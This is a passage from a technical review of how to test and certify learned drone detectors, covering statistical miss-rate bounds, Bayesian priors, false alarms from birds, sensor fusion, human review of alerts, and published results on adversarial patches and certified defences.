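Encounters can be correlated too. Suppose a team flies 15,000 trials in 150 days, 100 a day, and the flights on any one day have a correlation of 0.05 because they share the weather, the pilot and the drone. The design effect is 5.95, so the trials provide about as much information as 2,500 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, since the formula describes the spread of an average and works less well when misses are very rare. A test with no misses also can't show how misses cluster, so the team would have to get the correlation from another source. The safest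 course is to spread the flights over many days, sites, pilots and types of drone.

### When the limit is much lower

Some safety objectives are far stricter than 2 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss the best-known one, which allows a civil aircraft system less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They point out that this is not excessive, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

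Testing alone cannot show that a system meets such a limit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

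Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend for six programs. For the first, the trend reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain late in testing rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold.

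Several of the systems described earlier have limits in this range. The lane-keeping system, which is allowed to fail once in 100 million hours, would need 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one car. The freight train, which is allowed to overlook one obstacle in 10 million hours, would need 30 million hours, which 100 trains running day and night would complete in 34 years. A limit of 1 in 400 for a drone detector is well outside this range, so the argument is no reason to avoid statistical testing for that detector.

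Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly, because testers can then get through many years of use in a short time. A drone detector at a quiet airport seems to qualify, since a computer can process a year of recorded incursions in minutes. But somebody has to record the incursions first, and replaying the same recording adds no new encounters.

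IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety-related electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which they then update with the test results.

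The update adds little if the prior is vague. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the probability of another t hours without a failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore only 50%. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants to conclude that the median time to the next failure is a million hours, essentially has to believe that before testing.

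A detailed prior is also risky. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify. Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

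Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the basic version. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit b. For a test without failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n successes, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is then:

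confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the sign detector, b is 2 in 10,000. If the developers aimed for a miss rate ten times lower, 2 in 100,000, the formula gives these results:

| Confidence before the test that the detector meets the stricter goal | Encounters without a miss needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28,600 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 90% | 4,150 |

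An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs a slightly longer test than the 15,000 encounters that the ordinary calculation requires. The approach shortens the test only for an assessor who is already fairly confident. Bloomfield and colleagues reach the same conclusion for self-driving cars, where relatively high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

It is hard to find a basis for 90% confidence in a learned detector. Littlewood and Strigini examine the argument that a development method will work because it has always worked before. If an observer starts with no knowledge and the method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes with no failures. Here, each success would be an earlier detector with a demonstrated miss rate below 2 in 100,000,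 and demonstrating that from tests alone takes 150,000 encounters per detector.

A single miss can also undo most of the saving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to tests with failures. The calculation then also needs a lowest plausible failure rate. Without one, the least favourable prior could put all the assessor's initial confidence on a perfect detector, which the miss rules out. If that lowest rate is one in a million, the assessor who started with 90% confidence needs about 30,400 encounters after one miss, seven times as many as before.

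Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor allows for the possibility that failures are correlated, a very long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence, and a test with some failures can be more reassuring than a test with none. A system whose failures come in long, rare clusters will usually produce an unbroken run of successes before the first cluster. As the run gets longer, this explanation becomes more likely relative to the explanation that the system is quite good. A few isolated failures are evidence against clustering. For example, a drone detector could have a perfect record through a dry summer and then miss many drones during a week of fog.

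### Testing around each image

Another way to get more out of limited data is to test many small variations of every image. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a reliability model on this idea. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network is wrong in each, and weight the cells by how often such inputs occur in use:

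λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input, λᵢ is the same probability for inputs in cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability, taken from the operational profile, that an input falls in cell i.

Dong and colleagues first demonstrate the model on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes.

1. They measure the smallest distance between points of different classes, 0.004013, and choose cells slightly smaller than this, 0.004 wide, so that each cell should contain only one class. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
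2. They estimate the operational profile by smoothing the density of the collected points.
3. They draw random points within each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. They add up the weighted results.

The estimate for λ is 0.0049, while the network's ordinary test error is 0.018. The gap is larger on a second synthetic dataset, where the estimate is 0.0083 and the test error is 0.080. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks being robust to small changes. But they assume that their data follows the operational profile, in which case the test error directly estimates λ and the two figures should roughly agree.

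A likely cause is how they handle cells that contain no labelled points. They let the network classify random points in such a cell and take the majority answer as the truth. If the network is consistently wrong in a cell, it is then counted as always right there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very poorly in some regions, and those are the regions that matter most for safety.

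The published 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899 also looks wrong. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published figure matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance of 0.000004. If 0.000004 is the variance, the bound should be about 0.009.

Images have far too many variations to divide into cells. The underwater images in one case study have 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers each. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimate the operational profile in that smaller space. They then test small changes to the pixels around a random selection of images and take a weighted average of the results.

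Dong and colleagues applied this to two YOLOv3 detectors. One guides a simulated underwater vehicle by recognising six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. The other recognises five traffic signs for a small wheeled robot in a real room. For each detector, they compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification rate. For the robot, it reduced test mAP from 0.99 to 0.80 and the average precision for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52, and they conclude that it may have harmed reliability there.

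The case studies show that the method can run on a real detector, but not that its estimates are accurate. Dong and colleagues compare the estimates with an unweighted version of the same calculation, not with failures counted on later missions. The model also can't supply a miss rate per encounter, because it covers only classification and leaves out whether the box is in the right place, how soon the detector finds the object and whether the system can track it. Small variations of one image, such as augmented copies, add no new encounters.

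Dong and colleagues also offer their model as a source of prior evidence for the Bayesian calculation. That could be useful if the assessor doesn't count the same images in both the prior and the test.

### Reused tests, wrong labels and simulated flights

All these bounds assume that the test results were not used to choose the detector. Suppose developers train 20 versions, each with a miss rate exactly at the limit, and test each one on its own fresh set of 15,000 encounters. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developers report only that one, the stated 95% confidence does not hold.

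Reusing a test set saves collecting new images but gives weaker evidence. Hoeffding's inequality can allow for a comparison of 100 versions if the developers choose all of them before testing, and Pai's required sample then grows from 26,393 to about 42,400 images. It can't easily allow for developers who look at the missed signs, add similar ones to the training data and run the test again. After a few rounds, the detector may pass because it has in effect been trained on the test set.

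The count also has to restart after every change. Bloomfield and colleagues require the tested software to be the same version as the software in the claim, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault. A reviewer of ordinary software can at least see which lines changed, but retraining a network can change every weight in it. A retrained version that finds the drones in front of trees may begin to miss others that the old version found.

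Labelling errors matter most when the permitted miss rate is low. Suppose annotators watch footage of 15,000 encounters and overlook 15 very faint drones. The detector will probably miss those drones too, but the test will record no misses. Counting the 15 misses raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 2 in 10,000 to about 15 in 10,000. Labelling errors can also make a good detector fail. If an annotator labels three gulls as drones and the detector correctly ignores them, the test records three misses. Staged flights largely avoid both problems because the drone logs its own position, even when it is too faint to see.

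Records from real use are often too coarse to bound the miss rate. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that record failures without showing whether each was a miss or a false alarm. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. They assume that the labels are correct.

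In one example, a safety monitor in a self-driving car makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. To calculate the miss rate, an assessor also has to know how many of those decisions involved a real danger. If 500 did, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.3%. Dividing by all 50,000 decisions would make that bound look a hundred times lower.

Simulation can produce any number of encounters with perfect labels. A million simulated flights without a miss give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the miss rate, but only for drones in the simulator. Dong and colleagues consider simulation acceptable if developers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and check it with at least some real tests.

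Checking the simulator against reality takes many real flights. Suppose testers repeat each real flight in the simulator and never find a drone that the detector misses in reality but detects in simulation. After n such pairs, the upper bound on how often this happens is again 3/n. Showing that the simulator hides a miss in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 flights therefore takes 15,000 real flights, as many as testing the detector without the simulator. Simulation is more useful for finding the kinds of approach that a detector tends to miss, so that testers can fly them for real.

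## How are rare targets and false alarms dealt with?

A miss rate covers only actual drones. At most sites, nearly everything a drone detector tracks is something else, usually a bird, so even a small error rate on those objects can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

### One drone in a thousand tracks

Suppose 1 track in 1,000 is a drone, and the detector reports 80% of the drones and 20% of everything else. The 80% and 20% match the limits that Belcaid and colleagues set, if their false-alarm limit refers to non-drones. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are drones, and the detector reports 80 of them. It also reports 19,980 of the other 99,900 tracks. Only 80 of its 20,060 alerts, or about 0.4%, are drones.

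If b is the base rate (the share of tracks that are drones), R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Better recall hardly increases the share of alerts that are real, which would reach only 0.5% even if the detector reported every drone. Lowering the false-alarm rate F from 0.2 to 0.001 raises the share to 44%, because F applies to 999 non-drone tracks for every drone track that R applies to. For nine in ten alerts to be real, F would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

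When only 0.4% of alerts are real, an operator who dismisses every alert without looking is right 99.6% of the time. Operators seem unlikely to keep checking carefully for long under those conditions. If the operator ends up checking one alert in four, people respond to only 20% of drones, although the detector still reports 80%. When 44% of alerts are real, the operator finds drones often enough to have good reason to keep checking.

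The right threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. At a false-positive rate of 0.2, responding to every alert means about 250 needless responses for each drone found, which makes sense only if missing a drone is more than 250 times as harmful as a needless response. At a rate of 0.001, both figures fall to 1.25.

Testers also need to look at the extra alerts that a lower threshold brings. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 tracks are drones, and lowering the threshold raises recall from 0.80 to 0.85 and the false-positive rate from 0.001 to 0.003. Across those 100,000 tracks, the change adds 5 real alerts and about 200 false ones, or about 40 false alerts for each extra drone detected, even though 22% of all alerts are still real.

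A threshold that suits a site in June may not suit it in October. If migrating birds lower the base rate to 1 in 10,000, the share of alerts that are real falls from 44% to 7%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

### Birds

Birds would cause most of the errors even if detectors classified them as accurately as drones. If 1 in 1,000 objects is a drone and the rest are birds, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of each will, on average, raise 999 false alerts for every drone it misses.

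Birds also look like drones. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) gives their similar signatures as one reason false positives are hard to eliminate. At long range, the camera records too little detail to distinguish birds from drones. *AVID* (Raghavan, Rao and Selvi, 2026) compiles 32,040 pairs of visible and thermal images of birds and drones, and 68% of the targets are only 8 to 16 pixels across. At that size, a few pixels of blur can blend a wing or rotor arm into the rest of the shape.

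Movement helps distinguish birds from drones, because a bird flaps and turns in ways that a quadrotor doesn't. *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification* (2022) therefore adds a network that classifies a series of images instead of one. It reports that an earlier tracker, which looked for drones in single images, failed to tell distant birds from drones in most scenarios. A gliding gull will presumably remain difficult to classify, since it hardly flaps.

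Public datasets for training detectors contain more drones than birds, the reverse of what a detector will meet in use. *LRDDv3* (Peterson, Mayers and colleagues, 2026) labels 93,652 drones and 6,031 birds, and describes an older dataset, BirDrone, with 2,617 drone images and 353 bird images. In *drone recognition using deep learning methods*, a comparison of image classifiers, the main error was classifying birds as drones. Every image in that comparison showed a bird or a drone, so it did not test whether the classifiers also mistake balloons or plastic bags for drones.

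In the Swedish trials behind *Real-Time Drone Detection and Tracking With Visible, Thermal and Acoustic Sensors*, insects and clouds, rather than birds, caused most of the false detections. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) also lists buildings as a cause. The causes vary, so an airport should log what triggers its own false alerts before deciding what to fix.

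### The Drone-vs-Bird challenge

The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Grand Challenge, a series of competitions, has addressed the confusion between drones and birds since 2017. The organisers supply labelled videos for training and test the entries on separate ones. *The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Grand Challenge at ICASSP 2023* (Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers released the 2023 test videos only a few days before the deadline. That left entrants little time to tune their detectors to the test.

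*Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti, 2025) describes the eighth edition, in which the team finished in the top three. The organisers provided 77 videos with an average of 1,384 images each. Birds appear often but are not labelled. The images contain an average of 1.12 labelled drones each, so measuring precision on these videos reveals almost nothing about precision at an airport.

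The runner-up in the 2023 competition estimated the number of drones in each video and kept only that many of the highest-scoring boxes in each image. This heuristic works well when every video contains a drone, but at an airport the right number is nearly always zero, which shows how far the competition is from real use. Laroca and colleagues decided against using this heuristic for a similar reason.

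Their own detector runs a YOLO model on the whole image and on four overlapping segments, then merges the results. If it loses a drone briefly, it fills the gap using boxes from up to six images before and after. On seven of the 77 videos, set aside for validation, it scored an average mAP@0.5 of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it processed only whole images. The average hides large differences:

| Video | Whole image only | Whole image and segments |
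|---|---|---|
| Best result (mountain) | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Worst result | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Hillside | 0.74 | 0.50 |

On the hillside, the segments magnified distant rocks and plants that resembled small drones. Recall rose, but precision fell by more. The researchers themselves sometimes mistook these objects for drones when they looked at the cropped images.

These scores are probably optimistic. Laroca and colleagues moved videos between the training and validation sets partly according to how the model performed, so the validation set was not independent of the detector. The organisers withhold the labels for the official test videos, and the paper gives only a ranking for those. Laroca and colleagues also found two training videos whose labels were out of step with the images, so some apparent misses were labelling errors.

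### Newer benchmarks

*LRDDv3* contains 102,532 images from 128 video clips, nearly all labelled with the drone's distance. Peterson and colleagues trained the same YOLO model at two input sizes. It scored an mAP@0.5 of 0.543 at 640 by 640 pixels and 0.822 at 1920 by 1920. This is strong evidence that shrinking the image makes the detector miss small drones.

The dataset is less useful for rare cases. The target in every clip is a DJI Mini 3, a small quadrotor, so a detector could score perfectly and still fail on every other airframe. Only 1,211 images show snowy conditions. Most images show a drone within 50 metres, and none shows one beyond 200. The researchers also removed videos in which the drone was out of frame for periods. About nine in ten of the remaining images contain a drone, which leaves too little footage without one to measure false alarms per hour.

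Peterson and colleagues also trained the model on four different datasets and tested each version on a fifth, Det-Fly, which contains drones photographed from other aircraft. The version trained on *LRDDv3* scored 0.485 and the one trained on the Drone-vs-Bird videos scored 0.484. They conclude that their dataset generalises well to other situations. That seems overstated, because another model has reached 0.966 on Det-Fly, and the Drone-vs-Bird version had the better F1 score.

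*CST Anti-UAV* (2025) tested 20 trackers on 220 thermal videos of tiny drones in complex scenes. It measured "state accuracy", which combines overlap with the drone while it is visible and correct reports that it has gone out of view. The best tracker scored 36%, compared with 68% on an earlier benchmark. A good score on an older benchmark may therefore only mean that its scenes were easier.

Benchmarks can also share footage. The images in *AVID* come from the Swedish recordings, and Laroca and colleagues used some of the same recordings for training. Testing their detector on *AVID* would therefore include scenes from its training data.

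### Evidence on rare kinds of drone

Some types of drone are rare, such as home-built fixed-wing aircraft, and so are some views, such as a drone only six pixels wide or one in front of a construction crane. Each rare case makes up so little of a normal test set that a detector could miss most of its examples with little effect on overall recall.

A stratified test set divides the encounters into such groups, and each group has its own upper bound on the miss rate. Suppose that 12 of the 1,200 trial flights at the imaginary airport use fixed-wing drones, and the detector misses nothing. The upper bound is then 0.25% overall but 22% for fixed-wing drones. If one real intruder in ten has fixed wings, the detector could miss 2.2% of all incursions because of that type alone, nearly nine times the airport's limit. The overall bound applies only if real intruders come in the same mix as the trial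 drones.

Raghavan and colleagues recommend reporting results by target size, with the number of examples in each group. In their data, only 103 of 35,952 targets are under 8 pixels across. If these 103 were independent and a detector found them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 3%. But if they came from five videos, each showing one encounter, the bound would be 45%. Testers should therefore report the number of encounters in each group as well as the number of boxes.

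Using more groups also raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong, as does testing more versions of a detector. For 95% confidence in 20 bounds together, the upper bound on the miss rate for a group with no misses in n encounters rises from about 3/n to about 6/n. To keep the original bound, testers need about twice as many encounters in that group.

Testers can collect extra data on types of target that have few examples. Sixty flights with fixed-wing drones and no misses would lower the upper bound on the miss rate for that group to 5%, provided the flights vary in weather, route and drone model. These flights don't measure how common fixed-wing intruders are. Testers who include them in the overall result have to weight them by how often such drones appear in use, or the rare type will count for too much.

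False alarms take much less work to test than misses, because any alert during drone-free hours is false and the recordings need hardly any labelling. The airport's limit was 0.05 false alerts an hour, and 60 hours without one would be enough to support a claim that the detector meets it. Those hours need to cover the times when birds are most active, so a quiet week in January would not be enough.

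Synthetic images can show combinations that nobody has filmed. *SimD3* (2026) simulates drones carrying payloads, with birds in some scenes and increasingly heavy snow in others. Such images can help train a detector and, like simulated flights, reveal its weaknesses, but they can't bound its miss rate for real drones. Peterson and colleagues note that transfer from simulated to real images is still an open problem.

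Artificial damage to real images has a similar limitation. Raghavan and colleagues provide seven kinds of damage, including blur, noise and camera shake, each at five strengths. Their mildest setting for random noise is about 17 times the noise they estimated in the original visible-light images. A detector that fails at that setting may still work well with the real camera.

A scenario test is a staged encounter expected to be difficult, such as a drone flying among gulls or rising from behind a hangar. Scenario tests are best at finding problems, because one failure disproves a claim that the system handles the situation, while one success shows only that it can. Testers can then use repeated flights to measure the problems that matter.

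### Confirmation by a second sensor

Few cameras can achieve a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 11,000 on their own, so most drone-detection systems combine sensors. Of the 144 systems reviewed in *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*, 55% used radar, 47% used visible-light cameras and 35% used thermal cameras.

Suppose two sensors each have a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and the system raises an alert only when both report a drone. The table shows the results for 100,000 tracks, 100 of them drones, if the sensors' misses are as strongly correlated as their false reports.

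| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false report | Drones reported | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second sensor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 11% | 82 | 109 | 43% |
| 50% | 86 | 504 | 14% |
| 100% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

If the two sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor removes 99% of the false alerts but causes nine more drones to be missed. If it repeats just one in nine of the first sensor's false reports, eleven times as many false alerts remain as with independent errors.

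How often a second sensor repeats the first one's errors depends on what causes them. In the Swedish trials, requiring two sensors to agree removed the false detections from insects, which makes sense because an insect in front of one lens is usually not in front of the other. But a bird 300 metres away is in view of both sensors and can resemble a drone in the data from both. Heavy rain, fog and snow also degrade both radar and cameras.

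The measurements in *AVID* suggest that a thermal camera may add less than it first seems to. Raghavan and colleagues cropped each target, reduced each crop to eight numbers and calculated how much the numbers for birds and drones overlapped. They used the overlap to derive an upper limit on the classification error, assuming equal numbers of birds and drones. For targets 12 to 16 pixels across, the limit was 0.148 with the visible camera, 0.198 with the thermal camera and 0.046 with both.

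The combined figure uses 16 numbers, however, and using more numbers tends to lower the limit even when they add no information. Entering the visible camera's eight numbers twice lowered its limit from 0.148 to 0.127. With four numbers from each camera, the combined limit was 0.140, hardly better than the visible camera alone. Raghavan and colleagues state that none of these figures is a detector's error rate.

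They also found that the two cameras often show the target in different places. In 16% of the image pairs they measured, the shift was larger than the target itself, so a system that requires the two boxes to overlap would reject some real drones.

A camera is better paired with a sensor that fails for different reasons. A radio receiver that detects a drone's control signals can't mistake a bird for a drone, because birds don't transmit. But *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* notes that modified and home-built drones often use non-standard signals, which such receivers detect less well. If the system raises an alert only when both sensors detect a drone, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more of these drones.

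If the system instead raises an alert when either sensor reports a drone, it catches drones that one sensor misses, but the false alarms from both sensors mostly add up. With the two independent sensors in the table, the system would report 99 of the 100 drones and raise nearly 2,000 false alerts.

A second network that examines the same image is a weaker check than another sensor. It helped slightly in the *AirTrack* tests, but when Laroca and colleagues tried it, it discarded many real drones along with the false alarms and made the overall result worse. Belcaid and colleagues plan to add an independent check to their system, but they expect it to be hard to find one that doesn't use machine learning, because the task depends heavily on images.

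### When people act on a false alert

Human review is the most common form of confirmation, but it can fail, as a case from a US school shows. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2025, an AI system that looks for guns in security-camera footage mistook a bag of crisps for a firearm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Four teenagers say police drew guns on them, handcuffed them and searched them.

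Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes two stages of human review. Staff at the vendor, Omnilert, check alerts above a set threshold and pass them to school security, and school officials then decide whether to involve the police. Reviewers had correctly cancelled the alert before the police detained the students, but this did not stop the response. The students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*.

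The school district connected the system to more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera raised one false alert in ten years, the district would have 700 a year, or about four every school day. Real guns in view of a camera are surely much rarer than that, so nearly all alerts would be false even with a very good detector. The reviewers look at the same footage as the detector, so an object that resembles a gun in that footage may fool both.

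Airports face the same problem when the reports come from people. Pandey (2026) reports in *Germany Airport Shuts Down After Three Pilots Spot Suspected Drone Near Runway* that Nuremberg Airport suspended flights in October 2026 after three pilots reported a suspected drone, and that a police helicopter failed to find it. Three reports are more convincing than one, but pilots on similar approaches could all misjudge the same bird or balloon. The failed search doesn't rule out a drone, because it could have left before the helicopter arrived.

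Documented misses by a learned detector are harder to find. The attack in Kuwait can't be counted as one, because the Army has not said which sensors failed. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* examined more than 200 drone incidents in Europe, and only 5% of the reports indicated that a detection system was operating. Even those reports can't provide a miss rate, because no one reports a drone that neither the system nor a person notices.

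## What can be claimed when someone is trying to evade detection?

Suppose the imaginary airport's detector misses 0.1% of drones that fly straight in and 30% of those that stay low in front of trees. If one intruder in 200 takes the low route, the overall miss rate is 0.25%, or 1 in 400, which is the airport's limit. If all intruders learn about the low route and take it, the miss rate is 30%, or 120 times the limit, although the detector hasn't changed.

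An average miss rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Pai proposes to reserve part of the sign detector's permitted error for disturbed or abnormal images, perhaps according to how often they occur. That could work for glare on the lens, because engineers can measure how common it is. But an intruder who finds a way to make the detector fail can use it on every flight, so its past frequency doesn't predict how often it will occur.

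The claim therefore has to be limited to a stated set of changes, such as every pattern that fits on one sticker of a given size. It becomes "no change within this set makes the detector miss this drone" instead of "the detector misses at most 1 drone in 400", and it does not cover changes outside the set.

### Attacks on the model

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a trained model fail. Researchers usually find the change by computer, and it can be tiny. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, attacked a detector that finds runways in simulated images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they limited the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 1. Spread evenly over one of their 1024 by 1024 colour images, a change of that size alters each pixel value by about a seventh of one brightness step out of 255. The detector's mAP fell from 95%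 to between 2% and 16%, depending on the attack.

Attacks of this kind require access to the image data, so protecting the camera network is the obvious defence. Most intruders, however, can only change what the camera sees. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes early physical attacks on detectors that altered whole stop signs, and later ones that hid people with printed patches and then with patterned clothing. Other researchers have since tried patches on vehicles seen from the air.

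A patch that works in an image file often works less well once someone prints it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares the average confidence scores of two detectors, each facing a different older attack:

| Detector | No patch | Patch added digitally | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

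Printing removed most of the effect, but other patches lose less. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patches against a detector that finds cars from above. In digital tests, patches around the car worked best and lowered the detector's score by 86%. In real scenes, a patch on the roof worked best and lowered the score by 66% to 80%. Whether the detector then misses the car depends on its threshold. A score of 0.9 would fall to between 0.18 and 0.31, so the detector would miss the car at a threshold of 0.4 but might still detect it at 0.2.

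Distance weakens these attacks. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches at up to 9 metres, and the average precision for people rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved away. A drone near the edge of a detector's range may be only 20 pixels wide, which leaves little room for a visible pattern, so there is reason to expect patches to work poorly on distant drones. Tests on people at up to 9 metres can't establish this.

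### Certificates from masking

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack in the stated set can succeed on a given image, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector and the defence. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, provide such proofs for an attacker who puts one patch, with any pattern, somewhere in the image. Their defence works as follows:

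1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced.
2. For each line, black out one side and run the detector on the other, then swap sides. This gives 120 masked images.
3. Run the detector on the unmasked image too.
4. Discard any box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap.

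If a mask covers the whole patch, the detector receives the same pixels whatever the attacker printed. So if it finds a drone in that masked image, changing what is printed on the patch cannot prevent the detection.

To certify an object, a separate program goes through every permitted position of the patch. For each one, it looks for a mask that hides the patch and still leaves a good enough box:

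(0.6 × m − o) / g > T

Here m is the area of the box found in the masked image, o is the part of that area outside the true box, g is the area of the true box, and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. The factor of 0.6 accounts for an attacker who creates a decoy box so that step 4 discards the good one. The decoy must contain more than 60% of the good box, so it still covers part of the object. Suppose a drone's true box is 100 pixels square and the masked image yields a box around exactly its left half. Then m is 5,000, o is 0 and g is 10,000, which gives 0.3. If every patch position allows a box at least this good, the output will always include a box labelled "drone" that covers more than 30% of the drone.

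The main results use T = 0, so any overlap counts. The final box can also be any size, so one around the entire image would qualify. Such a box might be enough to make an operator look up, but it wouldn't show where to look. When Xiang and colleagues instead required an IoU above 0.5, they could certify about half the objects in one dataset, and only against patches far from the object.

Certified recall is the share of all real objects in a test set that have such a proof. These are the results for a YOLO-type detector and a square patch covering 1% of the image, on two collections of everyday photographs:

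| Position of the patch | VOC (ordinary recall 80%) | COCO (ordinary recall 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Over the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The last row is the relevant one for an airport, because people who fly a drone can put a patch on it. For the other 82% of objects in VOC, there is no proof that attacks would succeed or fail. With two smaller patches, the share of VOC objects with a proof dropped to 5.1%. This is an estimate, because Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 pairs of patch positions on 200 images.

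These figures don't transfer to small drones. In a tile of 640 by 640 pixels, a patch covering 1% of the image is 64 pixels square, which would completely hide most distant drones. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that hide the whole object, since it then can't be detected. A sticker that fits on the drone would be far smaller, but they report no results for single patches below 1%. *DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier certified defence, also reports higher certified recall for classes of larger objects, which is discouraging for drone detection.

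Masking reduced average precision on ordinary VOC images only slightly, from 94.3% to 92.9%. But it makes detection much slower, because each image needs 121 runs of the detector. At the 15 milliseconds per tile that Belcaid and colleagues measured for their drone detector, eight tiles would take 14.5 seconds, and the airport needs its alert within 12 seconds. Spreading the work over eight graphics chips made the defence 6.6 times faster in Xiang and colleagues' tests. That would cut the time to 2.2 seconds, still too slow for the airport's one image per second. With further optimisation, Xiang and colleagues reached 40 milliseconds per image on VOC, so speed may be the easier problem to solve.

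### Certificates from random noise

Chiang and colleagues use noise instead of masks to certify a detector against small changes spread over the whole image. They make 2,000 copies of an image, add different random noise to each, remove most of the noise with another network, and run the detector on every copy. They then report the median position of each box edge across the copies.

If the attacker's change to the image has a total size below ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, that median must stay between two percentiles of the original positions, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues use ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles for the left edge are columns 300 and 304, no attack smaller than ε can move the reported edge outside that range. Chiang and colleagues combine the extreme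 positions of all four edges in the 16 possible ways and certify the box if the worst combination still has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. An object can't be certified if the detector misses it in more than about 7.5% of the noisy copies.

Certification lowered average precision on ordinary images from 48.7% to 32.0%, and certified average precision was only 4.2%. Running the drone detector 2,000 times on each of eight tiles would take four minutes. The guarantee also covers only very small changes to the image. Repainting a 20-by-20-pixel drone so that every colour value shifts by a tenth of its range is a change of about 3.5, ten times the limit.

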